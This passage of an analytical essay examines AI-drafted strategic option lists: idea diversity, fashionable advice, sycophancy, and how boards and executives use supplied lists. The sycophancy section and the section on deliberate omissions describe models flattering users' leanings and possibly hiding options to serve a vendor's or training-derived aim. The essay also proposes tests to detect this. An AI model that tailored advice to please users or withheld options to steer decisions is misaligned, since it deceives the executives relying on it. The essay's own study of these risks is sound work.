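| More space elsewhere | Lease a second warehouse; rent additional warehouse premises; buy one; build one; rent overflow space for Christmas; share a building with another retailer; open two small depots; lease an automated warehouse; move to one larger site | 9 |
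| Better use of the present building | Install taller racking; put in higher shelving; add a mezzanine floor; narrow the aisles; use robots to pack goods more densely; use software to reassign shelves | 6 |
| Somebody else stores the goods | Hire a logistics company; outsource storage to a specialist; have suppliers ship straight to customers | 3 |
| Less stock | Order smaller amounts more often; drop slow-selling lines | 2 |

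Three pairs of options differ only in wording, such as taller racking and higher shelving. A coder who merges only those pairs counts seventeen options, and one who groups the options by where the goods would be and who would look after them counts four. Both counts are defensible, because the number depends on how broadly the coder defines the decision, as it did with the materials for the heat wheel. A property manager needs the seventeen, while a board deciding what to do about storage is choosing among four.

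A count of four still doesn't show whether one kind dominates. The usual measure for that is the effective number, calculated from the share *p* of the list that each kind takes up:

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

The shares here are 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent, which gives an effective number of 3.4. If seventeen of the twenty options had been about more space and the other three kinds had one each, there would still be four kinds, but the effective number would be 1.8.

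Neither figure can show whether a kind of option is missing from the list. If the system had offered twenty variants of the first two rows, the list would have been just as long, and the executive would have needed another source to learn that she could hold less stock.

Embeddings can understate or overstate how similar two ideas are. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people both suggested eating more fruit, but their suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were worded differently. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope from a language model scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. In their comparison, embeddings made the gap in variety between people and models look two to three times as large as coding did. Both methods found a gap in the same direction, so embedding studies are still useful if the size of the gap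 isn't taken literally.

### One long list and many short ones

Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for ten ideas in each of 99 separate sessions. The table shows how many of the 810 possible combinations of the three labels each group produced.

| Source of the 990 ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
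| 99 people | 208 |
| GPT-4o with no special instructions | 89 |
| GPT-4o told to answer as well-known fitness entrepreneurs | 164 |
| GPT-4o told to answer as randomly chosen ordinary people | 208 |

Without special instructions, GPT-4o produced fewer than half as many different ideas as the people did. Within a single session, though, it was as varied as a single person, and both added about one new category with each further idea. The model produced less variety across sessions because all its sessions began with very similar ideas. The first ideas from ten people covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, while those from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7.

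A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse. Ten first ideas from it covered only 4.2 categories, compared with the three that ten identical ideas would have covered. Deng and colleagues suspect that as developers train models harder to give one reliable, preferred answer, the models' starting points become more alike.

One explanation for the gap is that people know different things. A birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that plans routes around migration, and a software engineer who prefers to sit might suggest turning workouts into a game. A language model has learned from both, but it blends what it learned and starts from the most typical answer.

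With a model's default settings, asking once for ten ideas seems to produce more variety than asking ten times for one idea, whereas with people it's better to ask ten of them for one idea each. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o generate product ideas for college students. They measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas, so higher scores mean more variety. A hundred sessions with one idea each scored 0.45, while longer lists from the same model scored 0.68 and human ideas scored 0.77. An executive who asks a model for one list of ten therefore loses little variety compared with asking one colleague. But if ten managers each ask a model for its best idea and bring it to a meeting, she may hear roughly the same idea ten times. This is why, in the ten-option example, a colleague's suggestion is likely to repeat the consultant's list.

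Better instructions can close much of the gap. Deng and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They also told it to draft short titles and make them less alike before writing out the ideas. With both instructions, 83 sessions produced 240 combinations, against 196 from 83 people. The drafting procedure did not help people, who produced 184 with it. Some obvious instructions backfire. Terwiesch and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o twice to make each idea bolder made the ideas more alike, and many ended up involving scents.

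An executive could use the same method by asking for warehouse options from the point of view of a driver, a supplier and a finance director. The evidence comes from gym equipment, so applying it to strategy is an inference, and the method only helps people who make the effort. The results from default prompts probably apply to more lists.

### Better ideas with something missing

Some defenders of AI drafting accept that the ideas are alike but argue that they are good. Terwiesch and colleagues took 200 ideas that MBA students had proposed in 2021 for products costing up to $50, and had GPT-4 produce 200 more. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average was 40 percent for the students' ideas and 46 percent for GPT-4's, or 49 percent when the researchers had shown it examples of good ideas. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. Having a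 model rewrite the students' ideas barely changed their ratings, so GPT-4's advantage didn't come from better wording.

GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students', with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43 against 0.22. This fits earlier work, including a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI help improved individual pieces of creative writing but made them more similar to each other. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three other teams and found less variety in the AI-generated ideas every time, though in one case the difference was small.

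On average, people were least interested in buying the student ideas that were furthest from anything GPT-4 proposed. This is a good reply to the worry that AI narrows the list, since missing options matter little if they are all bad. But an innovation manager wants the best idea, and a low average doesn't rule out an excellent one among those GPT-4 missed. Executives have the same problem, and most can't run a survey to check.

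Asking AI for more ideas fills the gaps in its list slowly. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest of GPT-4o's ideas. Going from 100 GPT-4o ideas to 1,000 reduced the average distance by about 12 percent, with no sign of levelling off. For the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell by only 7 percent. In the 2024 study of research ideas, the number of new ideas did level off, though the study's 0.8 rule may have merged some ideas that were really different.

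### Asking several systems

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the paper most often cited for the claim that all models give the same answers. It collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and found heavy repetition within models and strong similarity between them. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the paper reported that nearly all the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver.

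Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the example with 15 newer models and sorted the answers by what they compared time to. About 80 percent mentioned a river. The rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and many rarer comparisons, and weavers ranked only fourth. They also found that answers to the same request can have high similarity scores even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8, the original paper's threshold for convergence. The original paper's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of their similarity. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to have disproved one.

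In their data, most answers gave a single metaphor, but 132 of the 750 offered a menu of several. Of the 37 comparisons the models made, 26 appeared only in menus. Models evidently can produce unusual options that they almost never give as their only answer, so it matters whether an executive asks "what should we do?" or "what could we do?".

Schaeffer and colleagues criticized the original paper for having no human answers to compare with. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.86 between answers from the same model, 0.75 between answers from different models and 0.66 between answers from different people. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) also found that different models' answers to creative prompts were much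 more alike than different people's. So asking a second vendor's system adds more variety than asking the first one again, but less than asking another person.

Terwiesch and colleagues got a better result by mixing ideas from four vendors' models. The mixture scored 0.76 for variety, close to the students' 0.77. But the best of the four models also scored 0.76 on its own, and the worst scored 0.68, so the mixture mainly protected against picking the wrong model. That protection can matter, since OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't in the mixture, scored 0.50 because an oddly large share of its ideas were desk organizers. All these models came out before March 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas suggest that newer models' ideas are not reliably more varied.

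### From products to strategies

Findings about gym equipment and metaphors may not apply to strategic decisions such as acquisitions, on which there is less evidence. An early study, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), used data from a startup accelerator and a startup competition and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

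The closest later experiment, *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, was a randomized trial with 305 MBA students. It compared students who used a language model while defining the problem with students who used it only later, when generating and judging ideas. Help from the model increased the number of alternatives but, as the title indicates, reduced strategic focus. Wu's *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (2025) compared a traditional planning workshop with an AI-assisted one, using 32 managers in three Taiwanese firms. The AI-assisted workshop produced a broader range of options, and the managers thought it was more efficient. The study only weakly supports the optimistic view that AI broadens the list, because it had few managers and no proper randomization, though its participants do make such decisions.

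More options are worth having only if some of them are good, and recent tests of models' business judgment disagree.

| Test | What the models did | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EuroExec* (2026) | Six models answered 413 questions about executive decisions | Fell short of experts; Mistral Large, one of the six, solved 18 percent | Experts solved 92 percent of a separate set of 33 questions |
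| *Business Arena* (2026) | 15 models ran a simulated trading business | 51 percent of runs lost money | The best strategy designed by experts earned over twice the best model's average |
| *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) | Models ranked new ventures before anyone knew how they would do | Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one | The best of three MBA-trained investors reached 0.45, and the worst 0.04 |

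The models in *EuroExec* had no files, tools or background beyond the question, all of which a real executive could supply. Running a business also takes more than ideas. In *Business Arena*, models with similar results differed in how well they understood the market and how reliably they acted on that understanding. The ranking study is the most relevant to long lists, because somebody has to sort them. If a system can rank twenty options better than an investor can, reading them takes the executive much less effort than the earlier calculations assumed. But the study had only a few human judges, and ranking startups is a narrow task.

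In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), Felipe Csaszar argues that AI can do strategy, but not in the way most executives would use it, which is to ask a language model for the firm's next move.

### Fashionable advice

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, asked seven models to choose between opposing strategies and ran 50 trials for each average they report. The models overwhelmingly recommended standing out from competitors over competing on cost. They also tended to recommend using AI to support workers over replacing them, and pursuing long-term results over short-term ones. Answers differed noticeably between models on only one of the seven choices, whether to explore new markets or make the most of existing ones.

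In more than 15,000 further trials on GPT-5, the researchers tested whether better prompts would help. On standing out and on supporting workers, no prompt change moved the share of fashionable answers by as much as 2 percent. Prompts shifted the other five choices by 22 percent on average, but mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing that order made the fashionable answer 19 percent less likely. In other trials, describing the company's situation shifted answers by 11 percent on average, sometimes towards the fashion. When the researchers let ChatGPT choose both strategies, it often did, and they warn that a company trying to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither.

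Romasanta and colleagues blame the training text, which has far more enthusiastic articles about being unique than about supply chain efficiency. They point to Walmart and Costco as companies that did very well by competing on cost. But the article gives no figures for human consultants facing the same choices, who might follow fashion just as closely. Fortune (2026) suggests that AI may only be presenting an old problem in a new medium. Standing out may be the better choice for most companies in most situations, so a model that nearly always recommends it isn't necessarily wrong each time. The stronger evidence against the models is that they barely responded to details that should have mattered.

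The researchers supplied both strategies and asked the models to choose, so the results don't show that the models would leave cost leadership off a list they drafted. They recommend using language models "to expand options, not make choices", and asking for the strongest possible case for the unfashionable strategy. A model that always ranks cost leadership last could still draft useful lists if it always includes that strategy. If it lists only the options it ranks highest, it will leave others out, and the researchers did not measure how often that happens.

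### Options that suit the person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people said which way they were leaning on problems such as dividing an investment portfolio or forecasting the stock market, then received a model's advice before deciding. The model's framing was disproportionately sympathetic to their first inclination. The experiment by So and Imas with the chief executive's bonus suggests that models can favour the user's interests even when the user doesn't state a preference.

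When AI drafts the options, the list may consist mostly of close variations on the executive's favourite. If she writes that she is thinking of leasing a second warehouse and asks what else she could do, she may get little beyond the first row of the table. Flattery is one possible cause, but any option in the request may also make the others more similar to it, whether or not the user favours it. When Terwiesch and colleagues showed GPT-4 six successful ideas before asking for more, its ideas became slightly more alike. The executive can avoid both effects by asking for options before she mentions her own.

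The evidence on sycophancy has weaknesses too. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring it and no research on whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Agreement can also be correct, since an executive's first idea is sometimes the best one. But market forces may not fix sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people seeking personal advice trusted sycophantic models more, which gives developers little reason to make them less agreeable. Human consultants also have an incentive to agree with their clients.

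### Gaps and deliberate omissions

All the gaps described so far can arise unintentionally. No one benefits when o3-mini proposes desk organizers, and if a model were pushing a strategy for a purpose, reversing the order of the options should not weaken its support for that strategy so much. A system with an aim would leave out an option because it conflicts with that aim, which could come from an instruction, a vendor's commercial deal or the system's training. Better prompts and a second system may fill an accidental gap, but a system with an aim could go on hiding the option however the executive phrases the question.

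A tester could tell them apart by generating many lists and changing one thing at a time. The tester would need to start with an option that someone else has judged feasible, such as holding less stock.

| What the tester changes | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The option is missing from nearly every list | The system rarely produces it |
| The preference the user states | The option disappears when the user favours another | The system fits the list to the user |
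| Who gains from the choice | The option disappears when it would cost the system's owner money | The omission serves an interest |

If the option normally appears in 20 percent of lists and a stake cuts this to 5 percent, the tester would need about 75 lists under each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even a clear result in the last row would show only that the list follows the owner's interest, not whether anyone designed it to.

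Studies of product ideas give strong evidence that AI models leave gaps unintentionally, and the fashionable advice models give makes similar gaps in strategy lists plausible. The nearest evidence that a model would omit options to serve an aim comes from the experiments on bonuses and on giraffes' spots, which found that a stake can shift a model's recommendation or estimate, but neither asked for a list of options. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz have described how AI systems could quietly steer companies by leaving options out. But if a model omits cost leadership because few people write enthusiastically about it, that isn't evidence that another model would hide it on purpose.

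## Whether executives look beyond the list they are given

A drafter gains little by leaving out an option that the executive would think of anyway. In the ten-option example, suppose the retailer's executive sometimes adds one idea of her own, drawn at random from the nine options the consultant doesn't favour. Her idea has a two-in-three chance of beating option 7. If she adds an idea half the time, she still chooses option 7 in 67 percent of cases. If she adds one in a twelfth of cases, she still chooses it in 94 percent.

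An executive might treat the list as a starting point, because she knows things about the business that the drafter doesn't. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), people often put their professional experience ahead of AI recommendations, and one called the recommendations "just another piece of information for decision-makers to consider". Simon's students also tried to invent safer options than the ones he gave them. But an executive might instead choose from the list, because she is busy and may take a finished list as a sign that somebody has already done the searching.

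### Boards with one proposal

The most direct evidence on senior people comes from boardrooms. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) examines a year of complete minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The 4,758 pages cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. For each issue, Schwartz-Ziv recorded whether the directors had at least two alternatives, whether they followed the chief executive's proposal and whether they took an initiative of their own.

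Directors had more than one option in only 1 percent of decisions, and no company's figure was above 4.55 percent. This count is newer than Nutt's and doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But about two-thirds of the issues were supervisory, such as approving financial reports or the minutes of an earlier meeting, and few of those call for alternatives. Management had also dropped some options before the board met. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive told the directors which candidates he was negotiating with, chose one himself and explained his choice afterwards. The board voted only on the legal papers.

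Directors rarely added a missing option. They took an initiative on 8.1 percent of issues, but they added options less often than that, because the figure includes small changes such as revising the details of a lease. Many issues, though, were updates with nothing to decide. If every initiative concerned a decision, directors took one in about a fifth of their decisions, and option 7 would survive 87 percent of the time. They refused all or part of the chief executive's proposal in 2.5 percent of decisions, and in 1 percent of decisions on business issues.

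Some directors did ask for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. In a rare case, a board received two rival sets of accounting assumptions with very different effects on the company's results. The directors refused to choose and told the parties to agree on one set. They decided only after months of dispute, when they could no longer avoid it.

Directors can also see a problem and fail to act on it. Two boards each thought their chief executive's budget was far too high. One demanded a new budget with large cuts. The other approved the budget after the chief executive said that the board's intervention verged on a vote of no confidence.

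These directors were not typical, since ministers appointed them and most earned only $185 to $350 a meeting. The minutes also miss conversations outside meetings. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that interviews with directors of large American companies give a similar picture. But executives know their business better than part-time directors do, so they may add options more often.

### Examples and ready-made ideas

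Design researchers have used controlled experiments to study how examples cause design fixation, an unconscious tendency to stick to ideas one already knows. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) describes the classic experiment, in which two groups get the same design problem but only one gets an example solution. In a later version, the group with the example produced less flexible and less original designs. *Inkspire* (2025) summarizes a test with AI in which people designed an avatar for a chatbot. Those who used an image generator had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who used an image search engine or worked unaided.

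A written list of ten options may be less confining than a vivid example such as a picture. Two experiments with text are closer to an executive's situation. In one, *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people developed supporting ideas for a piece of writing. Some used a language model from the start, and others used it only after thinking alone. Those who started with the model wrote an average of 3.9 ideas, and those who thought first wrote 5.6. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in sixteen. There was clearer evidence that people who started with the model had ideas more like the model's, with a similarity score of 0.90 against 0.65 for those who thought first.

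*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared a model that supplied ideas all at once with one that asked people questions. People who were asked questions produced more varied ideas, by 0.39 standard deviations, and felt more strongly that the ideas were their own. But people who received ready-made ideas produced better ones than a control group. A supplied list can therefore improve the average idea while narrowing the range, as Terwiesch and colleagues found with product ideas. When the model supplied its ideas over several rounds, they were about as varied as those from the questions.

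These experiments measured people's ideas, not how often someone with a finished list adds to it, and the participants weren't executives with money at stake. The results make the pessimistic expectation more plausible, but the board minutes are better evidence of how senior people behave.

### Advice, seniority and time pressure

Researchers know more about how far people follow AI advice than about whether they look for options beyond it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choices. Eighty-one percent did, and 95 percent of those moved towards the recommendation, going about half the way. The researchers estimated that 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations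 reached the final portfolios.

These employees used the advice as a starting point in one sense, because they combined it with their own choice, but they all chose from the same eleven products. An executive could likewise weigh the drafter's recommendation sensibly against her own view and never ask about options that weren't on the list.

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and their forecasts got worse, while peer discussion made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. According to Dataconomy, a technology news site, the researchers checked the forecasts after a month, and ChatGPT users had also become more likely to give a price with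 decimals, a sign of overconfidence. The accuracy result depends on one share in one month, and the optimistic forecasts would have looked better if Nvidia's price had risen sharply. The study is still useful evidence that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift an experienced manager's view.

Seniority probably makes executives somewhat less likely to rely too much on an AI's list. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which experts tended to discount AI advice even when it was better than their own judgment, while novices followed bad advice without enough scrutiny. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar pattern in pathology, where participants with more clinical experience relied less on the AI. Time pressure had the opposite effect, raising the average reliance score of 28 participants from 0.48 to 0.54.

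High stakes may not make people rely less on AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose deferred somewhat more often to an AI that was wrong, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A senior executive may not be an expert on the decision she is making. She may know retail thoroughly but be a novice at buying a robotics company. Even if she is an expert, distrusting the AI doesn't add the options it left out. She may reject its recommendation of option 7 and pick option 8 from the same list.

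Most of the evidence on supplied lists comes from lists that people wrote. It may also apply to lists written by AI, because *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that identical advice changed people's beliefs in much the same way whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. The study used tasks for laypeople, so applying its result to executives is an inference.

### How boards use AI to prepare

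*AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) is the most detailed recent survey. Researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics ran it in early 2026 with Orgbrain, which sells software to boards, and collected 777 usable responses. About 57 percent of respondents used AI in board work often or occasionally, and another 16 percent had experimented with it. Respondents volunteered and tended to be keen users, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound for Norway. The table shows what board members who used AI did with it.

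| Task | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Drafting communications | 43% |
| Reading and summarizing papers before the meeting | 40% |
| Preparing the agenda | 32% |
| Risk assessment | 20% |
| Strategic scenario planning | 19% |

Directors therefore seem to use AI more to digest management's options than to look for others. A summary can even shorten the list. If management's paper mentions a rejected site in an appendix and the summary drops it, a director who relies on the summary won't learn of that site, and her options will have been filtered twice, first by management and then by the AI system. This is an inference, since the survey did not test the quality of summaries.

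Company and vendor surveys report higher use, but their results differ. In Morrison's *AI: Growth in Directors' Use Outpacing Governance* (2026), 82 percent of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66 percent in September 2025. They mostly used it to learn about technical topics, prepare for discussions, compare their company with others and summarize papers. The vendor OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), of 531 governance professionals, puts the figure at 92 percent. But *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a Deloitte survey, found that most respondents were unsure whether their directors used such tools.

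The vendors report much lower AI use for strategic work. In Diligent's *Boards Double Down on Scenario Planning, but 90% Lack AI Tools*, 84 percent of directors had significantly changed their scenario planning, but only 10 percent used AI tools for it. In Corporate Board Member's *A Pulse Check On AI In The Boardroom*, half of directors used AI to prepare for meetings and 13 percent used it for more strategic purposes.

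Lang and colleagues report no result on who writes the options, and the headline findings of the other surveys don't include one either. Someone may have asked without publishing the answers, but the published figures don't show whether an AI system drafted the three options in a board paper or only corrected the spelling. It would help if a survey also asked, "Who first suggested each option in the last major proposal you voted on?"

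### What company law expects of directors

Directors have a legal reason to examine proposals closely. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided in Delaware in 1985, Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, had arranged a sale of the company at $55 a share and brought it to the board at short notice. The directors approved it after about two hours, without having read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had not properly informed themselves because they knew too little about what the company was worth. They had considered only one offer, but the court did not require them to find a second bidder. A year later Delaware let companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, which weakened this legal pressure.

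*Ownership and Trust* (Langenbucher, 2025), a paper on boards that use AI, explains the reasoning behind such cases. Courts expect directors to "own" their decisions, and in return apply the business judgment rule, under which judges don't second-guess a loyal and careful board even if its decision turns out badly. Directors may take advice, but the more a decision looks like simple approval of somebody else's proposal, the less it meets the expectation of ownership.

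Delaware lets directors rely in good faith on the company's own staff, and on outside experts if they reasonably trust the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with care. Germany's highest civil court went further in 2011, when it said that board members must check for themselves whether an expert's opinion is plausible. The executive board in that case had relied on a law firm for a capital increase that turned out to be illegal.

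According to Langenbucher, neither jurisdiction has separate rules for machines that support a board. She argues that a board can use an AI system it can't explain without giving up its authority, because a prediction is only one uncertain element in a larger judgment. For example, a bank's directors might use AI to predict how customers will react to branch closures and still decide themselves whether to close the branches.

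Her paper is about predictions, so applying it to lists of options is an inference. A plausibility check would catch a bad option more easily than a missing one. Directors could carefully examine warehouses 7, 8 and 9, find each plausible, and satisfy the German test without learning that option 1 existed. Directors who are expected to own their decisions have a reason to ask what else management considered, but that expectation doesn't tell them how to find out.

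*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion about a contract and not about directors' duties, describes an executive who looked past the advice he was given. Changhan Kim, the chief executive of the games company Krafton, was considering firing the leaders of a studio it had bought. His head of corporate development warned him that dismissing them for cause would not cancel a $250 million payment and could bring a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT how to avoid the payment, looking for a way to do what he already wanted. It also told him that the payment would be "difficult to cancel".

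### Three safeguards

Executives can write down their own options before they see anyone else's, which takes only a few minutes. *Timing Matters* supports doing this, since people who thought alone first had ideas less like the model's and probably had more of them. The benefit may be limited, because employees in the pension experiment also chose first and most still moved about halfway towards the AI. An executive who has written "hold less stock" may lose confidence in it when she sees a polished list, but she will still have a record of it. She should write down more than one option, or she may record only the kind of pet idea that many of Nutt's managers started with.

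A second source can also draft a list without seeing the first. In the ten-option example this limits the consultant's power the most, and the forecasting experiment suggests that colleagues can correct one another. But executives have to consult the second source, and getting them to do so is difficult. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate seeking advice from using it. Participants play city managers who make forecasts. In one part, advice from one or two sources appears automatically. In another, they get a second AI system's advice only if they enter a code within a time limit. If many don't bother to enter the code, few executives will commission a second list, and the company would do better to send them one routinely.

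The second list also has to reach the people who decide. The Israeli directors with two sets of accounting assumptions tried to send both back and have the parties merge them. If staff combine two lists into one agreed paper, the board again has only one list to consider, as it would with a single drafter.

Finally, the drafter can report which options it left out and why. This is the weakest safeguard when used alone, because a drafter can't report an option it never thought of, and a dishonest one can leave the best option off the list of rejected options too. Explanations may not make readers more critical either. In the pension experiment, half of the recommendations came with a short rationale, and Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in how closely people followed recommendations with and without one. But the experiment tested reasons for a recommendation, whereas a list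 of rejected options gives readers something new to consider.

How the drafter presents rejected options could affect whether executives consider them. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), people making images examined more distinct ideas when a tool showed each one on its own card than when they used ChatGPT, where one participant said ideas were "kind of lost in the text". A company should probably list rejected options in a short table with the reason for each, and keep the prompts that produced the list. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, its note on the Krafton case, that executives' prompts may become evidence in court. That is a risk for the company, but a drafter who knows that someone may read the record later has more reason to be honest.

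Some vendors offer software as a safeguard. Diligent, for example, advertises an "AI Board Member" with the promise that directors will know "nothing was missed". If such a system reads only management's papers, it can find a cost in them that a director overlooked, but not an option that management left out.

### Withholding a good option

An experiment could measure how much power drafters gain by leaving out an option. Researchers would write a business case with one option that independent judges rate as clearly good, then omit it from the list that some executives receive. For the retailer, that option could be holding less stock. The case would have to include facts from which a careful reader could work out the option, such as sales figures showing that a third of the product lines hardly sell.

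The researchers would assign executives at random to four groups.

| What the executives receive | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| The case and the full list | How many choose the good option when they can see it |
| The case and the list without it | How many put it back |
| The case and a blank page | How many think of it unaided |
| The case and a blank page, then the list without it | Whether writing first helps |

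Every executive would be free to choose an option that isn't on the list. Raters who don't know which group an answer came from would judge whether it means the same as the good option, since an executive might write "clear out the dead lines" instead of "hold less stock".

Suppose 60 percent of executives choose the good option when they see it, 30 percent think of it when given a blank page, and 15 percent think of it when given a list that omits it. Omitting the option would cut the share who choose it from 60 percent to at most 15. The incomplete list would also have narrowed their thinking, because executives who received it thought of the option half as often as those with no list. If instead 30 percent thought of it despite the omission, the list would not have narrowed their thinking, and the drafter's power would come only from knowing something that most executives don't. If 55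 percent did, the omission would hardly matter.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 15 percent, the researchers would need about 120 executives in each group, or 480 in all. That is more than the nearly 300 who made forecasts about Nvidia, but still feasible. They could repeat the experiment with a different label on the list (AI system or consultant), a shorter deadline, or a longer list. They would also need several cases, because the option in any single case may be unusually easy or hard to think of.

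Executives may search less in an exercise than when their own money and reputation are at risk. A company could run a more realistic version with its own board papers. Once or twice a year, the company secretary would remove a strong option from the first draft, note whether any director raised it, and restore it before the vote. The directors would have to agree in advance, and knowing that an option might be missing would probably make them look harder.
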